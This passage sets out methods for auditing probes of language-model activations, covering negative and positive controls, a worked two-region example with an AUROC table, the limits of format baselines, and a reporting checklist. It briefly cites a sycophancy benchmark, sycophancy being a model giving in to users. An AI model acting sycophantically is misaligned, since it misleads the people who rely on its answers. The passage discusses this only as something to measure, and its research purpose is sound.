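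Braun builds a negative control from real text by randomly splitting items the model has never seen into two halves and treating one half as if the model might have memorised it. Over twenty repetitions of the whole protocol, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Some negative controls prove little because they can't fail. Ben-Ami and colleagues read the model's state mainly at the last token of the prompt. Before the first layer, that state is the same for every version of a question, so a probe on it has to score 0.500. They report this score as a check on the code and advise against treating it alone as evidence.

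A positive control tests for the opposite error, an audit so strict that it removes real signals. The researcher plants a signal of known size and checks whether the audit finds it. For example, the researcher can shift the activations of the positive items along a chosen direction, by an amount that should give an AUROC of 0.60 within every group. If the audit misses this signal, its other null results are little evidence that no signal exists. Adding a word to the positive texts instead would test more of the pipeline, because the signal then has to pass through the network. Planting more of the signal in one group than in another shows how much a correction removes of a property that is correlated with the group.

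In Braun's simulations, the test found the planted signal 82.5 per cent of the time when the surface feature behind the placebo was a good guide to how the texts differed, but only 45 per cent of the time when it was a poor guide. False alarms stayed at or below 5 per cent even with the poor guide, so a negative control would have passed both versions of the test.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has equal numbers of records from two regions, and each record's identifier begins with a digit that shows its region. In the first region 60 per cent of the records are positive, and in the second 40 per cent are. A researcher trains probes on two models, A and B, and tests them on 1,000 new records.

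| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Global shuffle | 0.50 |
| Region digit alone | 0.60 |
| Labels shuffled within regions | about 0.60 |
| Untrained network | about 0.60 |
| Model A, all records | 0.60 |
| Model A, within regions | 0.51 |
| Model B, all records | 0.74 |
| Model B, within regions | 0.72 |

The global shuffle shows no sign of a fault in the pipeline. The next three baselines all score 0.60, exactly what the two regions' shares allow.

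Model A's probe scores no higher than the region digit. Within regions, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.019 with this many records, so 0.51 is indistinguishable from 0.50. The researcher can conclude that the label is predictable from these records, and that a probe on A's activations predicts it about as well as the region digit does. There is no evidence that A represents the property, or that A's training contributed to the probe's score. The researcher also hasn't shown that the property is absent from A, because a true score of 0.54 within regions would be compatible with the result, and a nonlinear probe or another layer might do better. The test would very probably have detected a true score of 0.60, which is about five standard deviations above chance, and a positive control could confirm this.

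Model B's probe still works within regions, where the region digit can't help it, so the researcher may claim that B's activations predict the label within regions with an AUROC of about 0.72. This measures the effect better than the difference between 0.74 and 0.60, which understates it for the same reasons that subtraction is unreliable in general. A probe that combined the region digit with a content signal of that strength would score about 0.74 on the pooled data, so B's probe may well use both.

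To claim that training made the label more readable, the researcher still needs the untrained network's score within regions. That score is probably close to 0.50, since region alone accounts for the pooled score, but checking takes only a minute. Another test would train B's probe on one region and score it on the other. Even if B passes both tests, something else that varies within regions, such as record length, could explain the 0.72. The audit also doesn't show whether B uses the information the probe detects.

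### What the audit cannot find

A probe that beats a format-only baseline may still rely on format cues that the baseline left out. Braun therefore recommends publishing the baseline's list of features so that critics can add to it. An automatic search for cues helps, but a low average score can hide a strong cue in a few items. For example, LAION-MI, a dataset of images and captions, was filtered until the training captions and the other captions were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues then searched for rare words and characters that appeared mostly in the training captions. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, these words and characters identified 8.9 per cent of the training items, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best published method.

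The audit also fails if a cue and the property always occur together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes this problem in a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in to a user. The benchmark compares objections raised during a conversation with objections raised in advance, but its templates also differ in whether the objection names a particular answer. The reported difference mixes the two effects, and no reanalysis can separate them. Separating them requires a crossed design, so someone has to write the missing templates. Similarly, if every positive record in the region example came from the first region, the within-region comparison would have no pairs to rank.

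### What to report

- The claim, the definition of the label and the grouping variables
- What the split keeps together, and how many duplicates the search found
- The number of global shuffles, with their mean, spread and highest score
- The format-only score and the full list of its features
- The within-group shuffle and the untrained network, with the same choice of layer as the real probe
- The probe's score over all items, within groups and on unseen groups, each with an interval
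- The false-alarm rate in the negative control, and the smallest planted signal that the audit found
- The prompt wording, the layers searched, and the rules for averaging and cutting off text
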